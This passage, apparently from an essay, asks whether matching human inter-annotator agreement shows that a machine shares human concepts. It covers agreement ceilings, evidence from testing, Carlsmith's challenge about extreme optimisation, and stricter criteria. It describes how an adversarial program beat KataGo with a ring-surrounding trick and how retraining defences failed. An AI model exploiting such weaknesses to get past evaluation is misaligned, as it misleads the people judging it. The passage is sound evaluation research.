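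Another of their variants compares the model with separate groups of people. On conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed when everyone's ratings were combined, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. This is a good way to detect a model that follows the majority and ignores a minority. But it wouldn't necessarily detect the 12 errors, because the machine could offset them within each group just as it does overall.

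Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with people. That matters more for getting the right answer than for comparing concepts, since an error that people share is not a departure from the human concept.

We don't know how many real models resemble the machine in the example. The 49 cases in which a model raised agreement suggest that models often agree with people more than people agree with one another. Such models could make some clear errors and still match the human level of agreement, but these cases don't show that they make any.

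### Agreement between people is not a ceiling

If the machine corrected its 12 errors, it would agree with people on 980 items, which is more than the 968 on which they agree with each other. The human-human baseline is therefore not a ceiling. If a share *p* of people give the majority answer to an item, a machine that gives it too will agree with a random person more often than a second person would. The difference is

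*p* − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*)

For an 80 to 20 split, the difference is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so 100 borderline items make up for 12 clear errors. The difference is largest, at 0.125, when people split 75 to 25, so a machine needs at least eight borderline items to make up for each clear error. The difference is zero when people are unanimous or split evenly, since an even split leaves no majority to follow.

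Some researchers have nevertheless treated agreement between people as a limit on what a machine can achieve. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) made this the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*. They had 83 people label 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive, and trained classifiers on the labels. The Polish results fit the hypothesis. The classifier stopped improving at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.536, slightly below the annotators' agreement with each other of 0.571.

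In Bulgarian, though, the classifier scored 0.378 while annotator agreement was 0.367, a difference small enough to be chance. The German classifier also scored higher than annotator agreement. Mozetič and colleagues conclude that when agreement is below about 0.4, it is a poor guide to how well a classifier can do. Two people had labelled over 90% of the German tweets, and one was much less self-consistent than the other, so the low agreement partly reflected one person's unreliability. James cites later work by Richie and colleagues, who also advise against treating annotator agreement as a hard limit on classifier performance.

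One medical program seems to have far exceeded the supposed ceiling. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, and doctors judge whether a recording is normal. Because experts often disagree, some researchers conjectured that no program would get much more than 90% of a standard collection right. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2024) reported 99.0%. Earlier programs had usually judged short stretches of a recording and averaged the results, which could hide a brief abnormality. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a second program to combine the judgements.

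The test contained only 276 recordings, from a collection that its makers had selected to suit machine learning. On a larger and more varied collection, the method reached 86.7%, which Zhu and colleagues describe as close to the assumed ceiling. A program can also learn the habits of whoever assigned the labels, so matching one set of labels is different from agreeing with a randomly chosen doctor. The result refutes the conjecture about that collection, but it doesn't show that the program understands "abnormal" better than doctors do.

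### The same standard and the same evidence

Those who argue that human-level agreement is enough assume that a given rate of agreement is equally good evidence about a person and a machine. For people, common origins also count as evidence, so someone who gives the usual answers to 100 questions will probably give the usual answers to the next 100.

It is fair to want more evidence about an unfamiliar machine than about a person, even when we hold both to the same standard, because we know less about the machine beforehand. Suppose that a person or machine with the human concept has a 90% chance of passing a certain test, and one with a different concept has a 10% chance. If 95% of people have the human concept, then 99.4% of the people who pass will have it. If we initially give the machine a 50% chance of having the concept, passing the same test raises that to 90%.

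A defender can reply that wide and varied testing could supply the evidence that the machine's origins don't. In the example, passing a second test of the same quality would raise the machine's chance to 98.8%, and passing a third to 99.9%. Common origins are only indirect evidence of how someone will answer, so enough direct evidence should be able to replace them. Otherwise we would have to say that a machine could never have a human concept, whatever it did, just because of its origins.

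This reply seems right in principle, but the calculation works only if the tests are independent. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them will keep passing tests on ordinary photographs, because each test repeats the same conditions. Further tests add much more if they can expose different faults, for example by using drawings, cows on beaches, or questions about what being a cow implies.

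A long run of correct answers is also limited evidence. If a machine makes no errors on *n* randomly chosen items, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such items is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 correct answers, the rate is probably below one in a thousand. That is reassuring if later items are chosen in the same way, but not if something selects the items the machine gets wrong.

### How selection finds rare errors

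Suppose the 1,000 items are toy designs, and the machine judges whether each is safe for a toddler. Its 12 clear errors are dangerous toys that it classifies as safe. A manufacturer who picked a design at random would have a 1.2% chance of getting one of these. But if the manufacturer picks the cheapest design classified as safe, and leaving off a guard makes a toy cheaper, that design may well be one of the 12. A search can therefore find the machine's mistakes without anyone looking for them, if the mistakes tend to have the property being searched for.

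A search can still work well with an imperfect system, however. Suppose a system scores every option, and no score differs from the option's true value by more than ε. The option with the highest score can then be at most 2ε worse than the best option, because the system can overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε. With a bound of 0.1 on a ten-point scale, the chosen option would be at most 0.2 points worse than the best one.

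A search goes badly wrong when the system greatly misjudges even one option. The rate of agreement measures how common errors are but not how large the largest one is, and a thorough search is likely to pick an option that the system overrates by a wide margin. Adversarial images are an extreme case, because the attacker searches directly for pictures that a classifier gets wrong.

Go programs provide an example. By 2022, the program KataGo was far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. Amateurs could defeat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its best-known trick was to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then gradually surround the ring. KataGo didn't react until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine,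 a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a leading program.

Ordinary games had barely revealed this weakness, since good opponents seldom play towards such positions. KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. The defences helped against attacks the programs had already faced, but newly trained attackers could still beat every defended program.

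The Go case is only an analogy for the 968 items, because winning at Go is different from agreeing with people. Still, beginners learn that surrounded stones are in danger, and a superhuman program failed to apply this to one unusual shape. People may have similar weaknesses that nobody has found. An attacker can play millions of games against a fixed copy of a program, but a person would get tired and learn from losing.

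### Carlsmith's challenge

Yudkowsky thinks that if a very powerful system used this kind of selection to find the best possible world, even a slight difference between its values and ours would lead it to one we would find nearly worthless. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith points out that people's values also differ from one another. If small differences have this effect under extreme optimisation, each of us should fear a world optimised by another person.

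The challenge is about values, but it also applies to concepts because values contain them. Two people may both want everyone to be happy but disagree about whether a pleasant life cut off from reality counts as happiness. If each person's concept of happiness guided a search for the happiest possible world, the two searches could lead to entirely different futures.

The challenge can either support or undermine the sufficiency argument. Someone who thinks it absurd to fear other people's values may conclude that the differences between people are harmless, and that a machine that differs from us no more than we differ from each other is harmless too. But someone who accepts the fear will conclude that agreement at the human level isn't enough even between people.

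One reply is that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". The research on penguins doesn't test it, since the participants had no chance to reflect together.

In a LessWrong discussion, *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one reader replied that the same fear would apply to population growth. It constantly adds people who don't share our exact values, but it doesn't seem to make our own lives worse, because newcomers also work, trade and invent things. A critic answered that ordinary life involves no extreme optimisation. Practically nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and what Alice normally does won't leave Bob worse off. The problem would arise if Alice gained the power to rearrange the galaxies as she liked.

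The critic and the first reader also disagreed about why people get along. The critic thought that society depends on most people caring about each other somewhat and behaving decently when nobody is watching. The first reader gave more weight to self-interest, since even a selfish baker sells bread and has reason to avoid a reputation for fraud. On either account, people are safe with one another because of things like limited power, mutual concern and the need to cooperate, rather than because their concepts are similar. A machine could agree with people as often as they agree with each other, on any list of items, even if none of these safeguards applied to it.

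Another contributor questioned whether people have exact values that a machine could slightly miss. Working out what someone values always involves choices, such as what to do when they say different things at different times. A reader who agreed proposed that machines should study human values as scientists study anything else, and should not trust their models of those values beyond the range that the evidence supports. That would reduce the danger by restricting the search instead of making the concepts match perfectly, and it would help whether the differences were like those between people or alien.

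Another reply depends on where the differences fall. If people differ from each other mainly on borderline cases, a search guided by another person's concept of a chair might fill my house with bar stools. A search guided by the machine with 12 clear errors might fill it with things that nobody would call chairs. But this difference helps only while the search stays among familiar things. Extreme optimisation would probably lead to things that nobody has yet considered, where there may be no clear cases and we have no measurements of how much people would agree. Carlsmith's challenge remains serious for such cases.

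### Stricter criteria

The defence of the sufficiency argument was that any stricter rule may disqualify some people. Whether that is a good objection to a stricter rule depends on the rule.

The most obvious rule is to require agreement on clear cases and ignore borderline ones. The machine in the example fails this rule, but so do some people if no errors are allowed. Someone who slips once in every 300 clear items will make about three errors in 900. Researchers can remove most slips by asking each question again later and counting only errors that recur. They can then compare the machine with the range of individual people instead of with perfection, which applies one standard to everyone and lets nearly all people pass. If nobody in a large and varied group repeats more than three errors, a machine that repeats 12 is outside the human range.

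A second possibility is to require agreement even on cases found by deliberately searching for the machine's errors. Ordinary image classifiers do badly on this test, and so did the Go programs. But perhaps every person would also fail if someone searched their responses as thoroughly. If so, it would be unfair to deny that a machine has a concept merely because such a search found an error. But fairness has little to do with whether to let the machine guide a search, because the manufacturer would still end up with a dangerous toy even if a similar search could have fooled a human inspector.

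We should not also require a machine to make the same errors as people, because two people's errors often overlap only modestly. A person who made no errors would have an error consistency of zero with everyone else, but it would be strange to say they lacked the concept. Shared errors are better used as evidence, since a machine that fails on the same items as people, and in the same way, probably sorts them by similar features. A machine that makes fewer errors may simply be better at the task.

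The fourth criterion is how a machine responds to correction. Someone who thinks that a haiku's middle line has eight syllables can usually correct the mistake in every poem after hearing the rule once. If a machine corrects the example it was shown but repeats the mistake in the next poem, it probably hasn't learned the rule. The repairs to the Go programs look more like this second case, though the programs were retrained, not given an explanation. To tell learning from memorising, researchers would have to test machines on cases that the explanation didn't mention.

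Some people would fail this too, because they are stubborn, very young or confused by the explanation. There is hardly any evidence on how many would, so we can't yet say what range of responses to correction is normal for people, or whether a particular machine falls outside that range.

Using several of these criteria together would exclude more people, but if researchers set each of the four at a level that 99% of people reach, at most 4% would fail one or more. We needn't say that those people lack the concept. A person blind from birth may know nearly everything about flamingos except that they are pink, and we can describe that gap exactly without denying that the person knows what a flamingo is. We can describe a machine's gaps in the same way, and a list of them is more useful to anyone deciding what the machine should be allowed to do than a verdict on whether it has the concept.
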